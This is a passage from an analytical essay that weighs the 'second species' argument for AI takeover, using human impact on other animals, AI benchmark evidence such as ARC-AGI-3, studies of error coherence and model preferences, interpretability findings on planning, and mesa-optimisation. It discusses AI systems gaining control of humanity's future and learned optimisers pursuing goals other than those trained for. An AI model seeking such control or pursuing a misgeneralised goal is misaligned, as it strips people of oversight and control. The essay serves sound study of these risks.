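Ngo describes the feature more carefully than the short versions of the argument do. He writes that intelligence gives humans control by letting them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs would then have to surpass people at the tasks that keep people in control, and scoring higher on a test would not be enough. His full argument is that people will build much more intelligent AIs, that these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with ours,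 and that they will gain control of humanity's future. The comparison with gorillas is relevant mainly to the last claim.

Human impact on other species can be read as supporting either the weak conclusion that a cognitive difference can give one species control over another's fate, or the much stronger one that it usually does. Oxford University Press describes Bostrom's book in weak terms, saying that if machines surpassed us as we surpass other animals, they "could" become as powerful relative to us as we are to them. Edoardo Campanella, in an opinion piece for the Taipei Times, comes close to the strong reading when he writes that humans developed much bigger brains, "leading to effective world domination". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that our intelligence gives us power over other species, and that by building superhuman systems we take on the problem of keeping power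 forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves.

The weak reading is enough to justify caution but not enough to support step 4, a claim about what machines with much more intelligence *would* do to the balance of power. That claim requires either the strong reading or a separate reason that applies to machines in particular.

### What has happened to other animals

Biomass, the total weight of a group of living things, roughly indicates how much of the world's food and space the group takes up. These mammal figures come from Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), and the weights are calculated from the shares.

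| Group | Share of all mammal biomass | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock and pets | 59% | 650 million tonnes |
| Humans | 36% | 400 million tonnes |
| Wild mammals, on land and at sea | 5% | 55 million tonnes |

The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. The estimate for wild mammals is the least certain, because researchers had global population reports for only about 6% of land species and used a statistical model for the rest, although the species with reports make up most of the weight. Critics proposed using local population densities instead. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) repeated that calculation in *Reply to Santini et al* and got 55 million tonnes for 158 species, which they considered unreasonably high. Even if all of that were added to the existing estimate, wild mammals would still make up less than 10% of the total.

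Estimates of the past are much less certain. Our World in Data reports that the biomass of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85% in 100,000 years. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that the starting figure comes from a 2008 estimate whose author used the inputs he found most reasonable, and that the media have largely ignored the uncertainty. If large plant-eaters were more common than he assumed, the fall was even larger.

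The largest animals were the most likely to die out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land animals weighing a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. The survivors are elephants, rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two species of wild cattle. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and many others disappeared, mostly within the last 50,000 years. Few small mammals died out in the same period. More recent losses are smaller but continuing. *Circling the drain* reports that just under 700 vertebrate species have gone extinct, at least in the wild, since about 1500.

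### The dispute over climate

The large animals disappeared during a period of big swings in climate, which may have caused some of the losses. Svenning and colleagues argue that climate had little to do with it. Faunas rich in large animals had been normal for at least 30 million years, through many earlier ice ages. The extinctions also happened at very different times on different continents, and the biggest species tended to vanish after people arrived or became more numerous. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, had reached the same conclusion by comparing losses country by country. Jens-Christian Svenning worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent.

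Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 surviving large species to reconstruct their past population sizes, and found that 91% had declined. The declines became common on every landmass between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the spread of *Homo sapiens* explained them better than climate did.

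It is less clear whether humans caused the megafauna extinctions in North America. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, reasoned that if hunters caused the extinctions, human numbers should have risen as animal numbers fell. They estimated both from the number of radiocarbon dates from each period. Three extinctions seemed linked to hunting, while five fitted climate change better. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, object that this method confuses real changes in population with uncertainty in the dates. Their own analysis favours climate. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review of extinctions in past periods of climate change, describes the relative roles of climate and humans as extensively debated.

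Humans probably caused most of the losses worldwide, since a climatic explanation has to fit very different dates on different continents and explain why small animals mostly survived. The North American results weaken the case for that continent. But the lack of a link with human population growth doesn't rule out hunting, because a few people can do great damage to animals that breed slowly. Suppose a population of 10,000 large animals shrinks by 1% a year. About 7,400 are left after 30 years, a long career for a hunter, and fewer than 100 after 460 years.

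### Mostly side effects

No hunter in this example wanted the animals to die out, and the extinction harmed the hunters' descendants, who lost a source of meat. By Yudkowsky's measure, the extinction counts as very little optimisation because it ranks low in the hunters' own preferences. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. The hunters had this power over any animal they chose to kill, but not over the future of the herd. The extinctions therefore show that humans had a huge impact, but they are weaker evidence that humans were in control.

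Most of the harm people do to wild animals today is also a by-product of something else. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* attributes the global decline in biodiversity mainly to changes in land use and other human impacts, and reports that livestock production occupies over a quarter of the world's land. Farmers clear forest for pasture, and the animals that lived there lose their food and shelter. Ships' crews carried rats to islands where birds nested on the ground, and the rats ate the eggs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the current mass extinction as a case of catastrophic harm without intent. The record supports step 5 of the superintelligence argument to the extent that it shows a powerful species can ruin others without ill will.

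Gorillas fit the pattern. People hunt them and clear their forests, and snares set for antelope also catch them. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classes both gorilla species as critically endangered. But mountain gorillas, a subspecies that lives in Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, increased from about 680 in 2008 to just over 1,000 in 2018, when the IUCN moved them to the less severe category of endangered. Rangers guard them and remove snares, and vets treat the injured.

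Other animals have recovered on a larger scale. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's beaver and bison populations have each grown more than 160-fold since the early 1960s, and its grey wolf population more than 18-fold. They attribute this to greater tolerance among people, and the wolves recovered without becoming more intelligent.

Recoveries are consistent with the gorilla problem, because recovering species depend on human decisions just as declining ones do. Mountain gorillas increased because enough people decided to protect them, and they could decline again if people stopped. A more powerful species sometimes chooses to protect a weaker one, which offers some hope to people worried about superintelligence, but the weaker species doesn't make that choice. About 47% of living mammal species that weigh 10 kg or more are still threatened with extinction.

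### Does the cleverer species usually win?

To test the strong reading, we need a way to judge intelligence that doesn't already include success at achieving goals. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. More intelligent species are then better at achieving their goals by definition, and no facts about gorillas could show otherwise. A commenter on Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* raised this objection and asked for a definition that leaves open whether being smarter helps. The report's conclusion goes some way towards this by referring to generalisable cognitive skills used to understand the world. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, is more explicit. By "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning and communicating, and he explicitly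 excludes "optimization power".

With intelligence understood this way, Carlsmith finds the comparison between humans and chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, adds that chimpanzees share forests with leopards and are presumably cleverer, but leopards still kill chimpanzees, and chimpanzees don't remake the forest to suit themselves. The post is by a self-described non-expert, who knows of no pattern in which smarter animals escape danger from less smart ones, wipe them out or control the local ecosystem.

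Laplace's rule gives a crude idea of how much such cases matter. After one success and no failures, the rule gives a 2/3 chance of another success. If the chimpanzee's relations with mice and leopards count as two failures, the chance drops to 2/5. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody chose the pairs at random. Human dominance over gorillas, tigers and whales has the same cause in each case, so it is closer to one success than to three.

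Cleverness may also matter less in a conflict than people expect. A commenter on the post describes the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often hold back from fighting. Suppose two animals meet over food worth 2 points, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth 4. Hawks always fight, while doves share with each other and retreat from hawks. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2, two doves get 1 each, and two hawks get −1 each on average. Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so the population settles at half of each, with every animal averaging 0.5 points. At that point neither type gains by switching, and neither eliminates the other.

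In a related game, a player can even gain by giving up a choice. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. If one visibly locks her steering wheel, the other's best response is to swerve, however clever he is. This is a good reason to doubt that the more intelligent side wins every contest. But these games fix in advance what each side can do, and conflicts between people and leopards don't.

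Introduced species provide a different kind of counterexample. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses them rather than predators as a comparison for AI, because newcomers with structural advantages, such as fast breeding or a lack of natural enemies, compete with native species for the same niche and can displace them. A weed can take over a field without any cognition. Greater intelligence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for one species to determine another's fate.

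### A possible threshold

The post suggests that the human case reflects a qualitative divide. On this view, below some threshold, small differences in intelligence bring little power, but a species that crosses it dominates all those that don't. The commenters disagree about what the threshold was. Several suggest accumulating knowledge over generations, as the cultural account holds. Others propose better weapons, perhaps as early as the bow and arrow, or shelters and stores of food. One notes that all the other comparisons involve animals with low absolute intelligence, among which strength and speed can easily matter more.

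A threshold would explain why chimpanzees don't rule leopards, so counterexamples like this would no longer count against the gorilla argument. But it also makes the strong reading harder to support, because the claim becomes that a species above the threshold usually controls those below it, and only one living species is above it. Humans and superintelligent machines would both be above it, so step 4 would need a further threshold of the kind Yudkowsky expects. The post leaves open whether that threshold exists, and the candidates that commenters suggest, such as speed, are based on features of machines rather than on the gorilla comparison.

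Neanderthals come closest to a second case. They too used tools and fire, and they disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. But nobody knows whether they died out because of worse reasoning, smaller numbers or bad luck.

### Animals that flourish beside people

Humans would have little control over other species if control meant keeping their numbers low. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* reports an estimate of 56 billion bats and 25 billion wild rodents, about seven bats and three rodents for every person. The world's cattle weigh more in total than its people. Crows feed on our rubbish, and microbes live inside us in enormous numbers.

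Defenders reply that a species can thrive in number without controlling its future. Cattle, for example, are numerous because farmers want milk and beef, and farmers decide where the animals live, which of them breed and when they die. A human future on those terms would count as a disaster even if the population boomed. This reply holds for livestock and pets, but works less well for rats and microbes. People have tried for centuries to get rid of rats and have mostly failed, and smallpox is the only human disease they have eradicated. Humans only partly control the future of rats, even though rats don't control it themselves. Carlsmith notes more generally that human control over other species still has limits.

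These limits don't track how intelligent a species is. Gorillas are among the most intelligent animals and are almost entirely at our mercy. Mice are less intelligent and much harder to control, and bacteria have no brain. If control grew with the size of the cognitive gap, we would have the most control over bacteria. An animal's size and how fast it breeds seem to predict its vulnerability to people much better, as the extinctions of large animals suggest. Someone who believes in a threshold can answer that all these species are so far below it that differences among them no longer matter. That is possible, but it means giving up the idea that each increment of intelligence brings more control.

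Humans may not have secured their own future either. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence appears to be the only survival strategy in 3.7 billion years of life to have threatened the existence of the species that has it, and calls such threats a "rapid and predictable" consequence of the trait. The danger from nuclear weapons is real, but evidence from one species is not enough to show that such threats are predictable, so this conclusion has the same weakness as the strong reading.

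### Separating intelligence from everything that came with it

Even from comparing humans and gorillas, we can't tell how much intelligence contributed, because human numbers, culture and technology grew alongside human cognition, and each helped the others grow. Suppose human power over other animals has grown a thousandfold since our line split from the chimpanzees'. Better brains might account for a factor of 10, with larger populations and better tools contributing another factor of 10 each. Or brains might account for a factor of 2 and everything else for a factor of 500. With only one species to look at, we can't tell which description is right.

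Some of the growth in human impact clearly came without better brains. According to Our World in Data, land mammals together weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, nearly all of them wild, and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. Wild land mammals now weigh roughly 20 million tonnes. On these uncertain figures, over two thirds of the loss happened in the last 10,000 years, when human brains can't have changed much. *Circling the drain* puts the human population 11,000 years ago at about 4 million, so it has since grown around 2,000-fold.

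The writer David Chapman, quoted by a commenter on the forum post, goes further. He claims that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies which greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. If Svenning and colleagues are right about the extinctions, he dates the change much too late, because foragers without farms, metal or writing had by then wiped out the largest animals on whole continents, which no chimpanzee has done. Svenning and colleagues also mention emerging evidence that the losses began with earlier human relatives. But foragers with the same kind of mind had very different effects in different places. Australia and its neighbouring islands lost nearly all their large animals, while losses in Africa south of the Sahara were moderate, perhaps because African animals had evolved alongside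 hunters.

The weak reading doesn't depend on how much intelligence contributed. A single case can show that something is possible, provided that the cognitive difference was among its causes, which supporters of the cultural account also accept. So none of these objections refutes the weak reading, as long as "a cognitive difference" includes the culture and technology it made possible. In a later essay, Carlsmith reduces the second species argument to one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". He calls this version "very far from airtight" too, but finds it a useful intuition. In that form the comparison conveys what it would be like to live with something more powerful, but the premise that machines would be more powerful needs separate support.

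### What would support the strong reading

Biologists could look for a general link between cognition and control by comparing many pairs of species that share a habitat. They would need scores for learning and planning that don't depend on which species dominates. They could then check whether the cleverer species more often determines the numbers and range of the other, after allowing for body size, population and breeding rate. The primate scores for innovation and tool use that Burkart and her co-authors describe would be a start. People have also released many kinds of animal in places where they had never lived, which is closer to an experiment. If cleverer newcomers displaced native species more often than equally numerous, less clever ones did, that would be evidence that cognition itself is an advantage.

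Positive results would still concern animals below any human threshold. To provide evidence about what happens above it, archaeologists would have to show that modern humans displaced Neanderthals by reasoning or learning better, not by outnumbering them, which would bring the number of known cases to two.

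## Whether AI systems are general and whether they optimise

Researchers can test AI systems repeatedly, whereas they cannot give a Neanderthal a reasoning test. If an AI system already has the capacity that the superintelligence argument attributes to people, step 3 of that argument is no longer a prediction. Generality and optimisation need separate tests, because a machine might answer questions on every subject without pursuing any goal, while a chess program works reliably towards checkmate but can do nothing else.

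### The general factor in benchmark scores

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems in areas such as coding and mathematics. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the same is broadly true of people taking mental tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

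Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a calculation on AI benchmark scores like the one psychologists use to extract the g factor. The first component captured about half the variation in scores, which is close to the figure for people. Models that scored high on a second, much weaker component were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

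In 2023 studies, Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found only one, according to the *ADELE technical blog*. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which must cover most of the relevant abilities before statistical analysis can show how those abilities are organised. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and testing AI may require a different set.

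Epoch AI warns that benchmarks will also seem more closely related when their results span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two old models score 20 and 30 in mathematics, and 30 and 20 in coding, while two new ones score 80 and 90 in mathematics, and 90 and 80 in coding. Among models of the same age, the one that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, but the correlation across all four is about 0.95 because the new models are better at both.

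Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and developers have the money to provide them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as we can't tell from people's test scores whether their abilities share a mechanism or help one another. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

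A newer result from robotics fits the deep world better. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for the previous version. Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots, which counts against the view that useful AI will come mainly from specialised systems. Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model, but outsiders can't tell how much closely related material the training included.

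If the contingent explanation is mostly right, AI systems can still become very broad, because developers can keep paying to add one skill after another. An advance in one area would then give little reason to expect advances elsewhere, as with a mind made of many specialised parts.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning something new

Scores on familiar subjects measure what a model can already do, and a developer can obtain that competence with enough training data. To measure the capacity to learn, testers need problems that are new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test intended to provide them. Chollet and the foundation designed the test as a successor to his earlier puzzles.

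The test consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers excluded words, numbers and pictures of recognisable objects such as door keys, so players can rely only on basic assumptions, such as that objects persist and fall. They also tried to make each game new, and considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions.

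The designers aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. With random play as the default in Yudkowsky's measure, completing a level that just meets this limit takes about 13 bits of optimisation. The player also has to discover what to optimise first.

For each completed level, the score is:

(actions taken by a typical successful human tester ÷ actions taken by the AI)²

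An AI that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more towards the total. A total of 62.7% could therefore mean that an AI completed every level with about 26% more actions than the human, or that it matched the human on most levels and failed the rest.

The foundation reports that humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is better than an ordinary person's performance.

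When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on 55 of the private games. "Effort" is the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
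|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long. The company had already found that these two settings raised an earlier model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again at every move, and it lost access to its oldest moves as the record grew.

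The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% thus seems to come mostly from memory. Some other harnesses help by supplying strategies that people worked out. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on others. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Part of the credit for such a gain belongs to the people who worked out the strategies, as the credit for Deep Blue's chess belongs to its engineers. A general-purpose memory contains no such strategies, so Astra still had to discover how each game worked.

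TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the second score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Using the same harness is the right way to compare two models, but the whole system matters when asking what AI can do in the world. People also do much better with memory aids, and the argument about superintelligence includes what they achieve with their tools.

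It is harder to tell how new the games were to Astra. The foundation believes that models had learned a great deal about its two earlier tests, whether or not their developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for example, correctly used those tests' code for colours though nobody had explained it. A developer could similarly train a model on thousands of generated games resembling the public ones. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which limits what such training could achieve, but nobody can tell from the scores whether a developer did this.

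Astra's efficiency surprised the foundation, which had expected even successful AI systems to need far more exploration than people. With OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By Chollet's 2019 definition, though, a fair comparison would also have to account for everything each player had learned beforehand, which the number of actions leaves out. The scores also exclude cost. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

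These results are good evidence that AI can learn small, unfamiliar worlds quickly, and they weaken the claim that AI systems only repeat what they have seen. But every game has fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. Nobody yet knows whether the same ability would let Astra learn a messy job in which success is hard to recognise.

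### The standard we apply to people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their claim that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

According to Erika Johnson's summary of the article for the University of California, a generally intelligent system must have abilities in many domains, including mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and must perform well in them. It needn't be perfect or know every subject, because no person meets that standard. It also needn't think as humans do or have a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser, and nobody thought this made him less intelligent.

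Chen and his co-authors then grade the evidence in three tiers, as one might for a person. The lowest tier is adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an academic olympiad and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is making revolutionary discoveries. They judge that the best models reach the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all humans.

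Chen concludes only that, to the extent that individual people have general intelligence, current models have it too. Chollet and LeCun could accept this and still deny that people or models have it. The article therefore gives no independent support to step 1 of the superintelligence argument, but it makes step 3 hard to dismiss as fanciful for anyone who accepts step 1.

The evidence in the first two tiers is mostly about competence. As Chollet argued about chess, competence is weaker evidence of an ability to learn in a machine than in a person. ARC-AGI-3 provides some of the missing evidence about learning. Comparing models with individuals also leaves out what humans achieve as a society, so a model could meet Chen's standard without threatening human control.

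*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, denies that intelligence forms a single scale with a human level somewhere along it. It defines intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments, and calls it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. A total score across all kinds of task would depend on how each kind was weighted, and equally sensible weights could give very different totals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no fact that would make one set of weights correct.

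Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Chen and his co-authors that one bizarre mistake doesn't prove a system lacks general intelligence. An image program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people who fall for optical illusions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are just as cautious about drawing conclusions from successes. A person who scores high on an IQ test may have other abilities too, but we can't assume that the same abilities go together in a machine with a very different design.

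They would mainly object to the choice of domains in a case like Chen's. Academics value Olympiad problems and PhD-level questions, and other lists would give more weight to seeing, moving and handling objects. But Chen's claim doesn't need an exact scale if it means that models now do well across a range of intellectual tasks as wide as an ordinary educated person's. On that reading it seems right, though little follows from it about how well they do outside that range.

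### What "more intelligent than humans" could mean

If there is no single scale of intelligence, "more intelligent than humans" needs another meaning. Epoch AI does give each model a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses benchmark scores to estimate models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale. The number can summarise which models tend to do better, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the method's assumptions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

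The idea of a superintelligence as far above humans as humans are above gorillas is problematic because comparing those two distances requires units of intelligence that mean the same thing at both ends of the scale.

Even the order can be unclear. Hindustan Times gives these scores for three leading models:

| Model | Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | Business tasks (AutomationBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 51.4% |
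| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Fable does better than Astra at both coding and business tasks, but Carbon is last at coding and first at business tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Carbon led one overall index by a single point, but trailed Claude Opus 5.5 at programming and three other models at knowledge work. Which model is labelled "most intelligent" can therefore depend on what the index includes.

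A machine ranks above a person under any weighting of abilities if it is better at all of them. Suppose a person scores 60 in each of planning, persuasion and repairs. A machine that scores 70, 70 and 65 ranks higher whatever the weights, while one that scores 90, 90 and 30 ranks higher only if repairs carry less than half the weight. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes something close to the first machine, so the objection that intelligence is not a single scale does not refute it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that machines like the second are much more likely, at least while AI systems work so differently from brains.

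The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick as calling that model "jagged AGI". A jagged system might still be more powerful than people. If it was excellent at planning and persuasion, it could hire someone to do repairs it couldn't do itself. But people could also exploit its weaknesses to defeat it, as ordinary players did when they found ways to beat OpenAI Five. We therefore can't judge step 4 from a total score. It requires a machine to be better than people at the things that decide who is in control, and good enough at the rest that nobody can exploit its weaknesses.

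### Systematic and inconsistent errors

An AI system may be broad and capable without being an optimiser. To test whether AI models optimise, researchers have looked for goals that predict the models' behaviour, a process of comparing alternatives, and goals that stay the same across situations.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated how models fail. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. One that had no stable goal, or couldn't stick to it, should make different mistakes each time. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks, usually at least 30 times, and split the errors in two:

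error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every mistake is the same, and 1 if the mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a bakery needs 100 loaves a day and lets an AI assistant place the order. The table compares four days' orders from an early version and an improved one.

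| Version | Orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 104, 112, 104, 112 | 108 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% |
| Improved | 98, 104, 98, 104 | 101 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The improved version is less biased and less erratic, but its incoherence is far higher because its bias shrank faster than its variance. A rise in incoherence therefore means that erratic behaviour makes up a larger share of the remaining error, which can happen even when a model has become less erratic overall.

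Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of models on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. Task difficulty could explain this, since difficult tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were more inconsistent, although about equally successful.

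Model size had a less regular effect. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

In another experiment, they trained small networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long path reliably. They expect advanced AI to fail more often in ways that resemble industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a bad goal.

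This is useful evidence against assuming that a more capable model must be more single-minded. But the measure compares separate runs, so it can miss coherence within a run. A model that adopted a different wrong goal in each run and pursued it persistently throughout that run would count as highly incoherent, and could still do a lot of damage. The multiple-choice results raise a similar doubt, since a person who guesses at an answer they don't know will also give different answers on different days. Hägele and colleagues partly guarded against this by letting the leading models assign a probability to each answer.

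They also acknowledge that their tasks had well-defined targets and, they believe, no serious flaw in what training rewarded. If developers reward the wrong thing, most of the error could become systematic as models improve. People who accept step 5 worry most about this case.

Engineers can also reduce variance. If the bakery averaged four independent orders each day, the improved assistant's total error would fall from 10 to 3.25, while the early version's would fall only from 80 to 68. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined a model's answers, though they note that an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. More recent systems can still complete very long tasks. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents over eight days to write a working operating system. One demonstration chosen by the developer can't show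 how often such attempts fail, but it does show that errors don't always accumulate until the task fails.

People would not score well on this test either, since some participants in the knapsack experiment found the best bag once and then missed it. Humans gained control over other species despite this inconsistency, so inconsistency in machines is not much of a safeguard.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

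Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for stable goals more directly in 2025. They gave language models many pairs of outcomes, made them choose the one they preferred, and tried to assign each outcome a utility that would explain the choices. Their method allows for some randomness in the choices, but a model should choose more predictably when two utilities are further apart.

Suppose a model prefers A to B in 80% of trials, and B to C in 80%. If its choices follow a single scale of value, with randomness that is normally distributed, it should prefer A to C in about 95% of trials. If it prefers A to C in only half, no such scale fits. Mazeika and colleagues reported that a scale fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and that larger models also came closer to valuing gambles by their expected utility. Some of the implied preferences were disturbing, such as valuing people's lives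 unequally depending on their country.

Critics object that a forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. They also point out that answers can change with the wording, the order of the options or the addition of a neutral option. A model might even answer consistently without having preferences, because it has absorbed what people commonly write about which outcomes are better.

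These results don't contradict those of Hägele and colleagues, since a model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still act erratically over a long task. The rankings support the view that utilities can describe some of the choices models make when asked. To show that models have goals, researchers would need to find that the same utilities predict what an agent does during long tasks, when nobody has asked for its preferences.

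### Planning inside networks

A description of a model's choices also can't show how the model makes them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have looked for signs that networks consider future steps before acting.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported one such sign in 2025. They had a Claude model write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of that line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line with a different ending. When they inserted the activity for another word, the model often wrote a sensible line ending in that word.

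Networks trained on games offer more evidence of direct optimisation. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with the program's separate search switched off. In positions that require looking ahead, the network represented the best move for its own next turn, and interfering with this information made it choose a worse current move. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues found that a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. This is what one would expect from direct optimisation, since stored answers improve little with more time.

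These experiments show that training can produce some planning inside a network without anyone programming it in. But the plans cover only a line of verse or a few moves, and the experiments give no evidence of a goal that lasts from one conversation to the next.

An AI system can also do some of its planning outside its network. In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code while playing. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would go, and it checked the predictions against what happened. A system that writes search programs and follows their results is doing direct optimisation, whatever happens inside its network.

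### Evolution as a precedent for training

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a general reason to expect training to produce optimisers. Natural selection is an optimisation process that favours reproductive success, but it produced people who pursue goals of their own. Training is also an optimisation process, because it repeatedly adjusts the connections in a network to improve its score. It might therefore produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which they called a mesa-optimiser. They thought this was more likely when tasks are varied and difficult, because a compact search procedure can handle situations that a list of stored responses would miss.

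The network's goal may differ from the goal it was scored on. Suppose a developer trains a network on mazes in which the exit is always next to a green lamp. A network that seeks exits and one that seeks green lamps will earn identical scores. They will behave differently only if somebody moves the lamp away from the exit. A lamp-seeking network that plans well will then go efficiently to the lamp instead of the exit.

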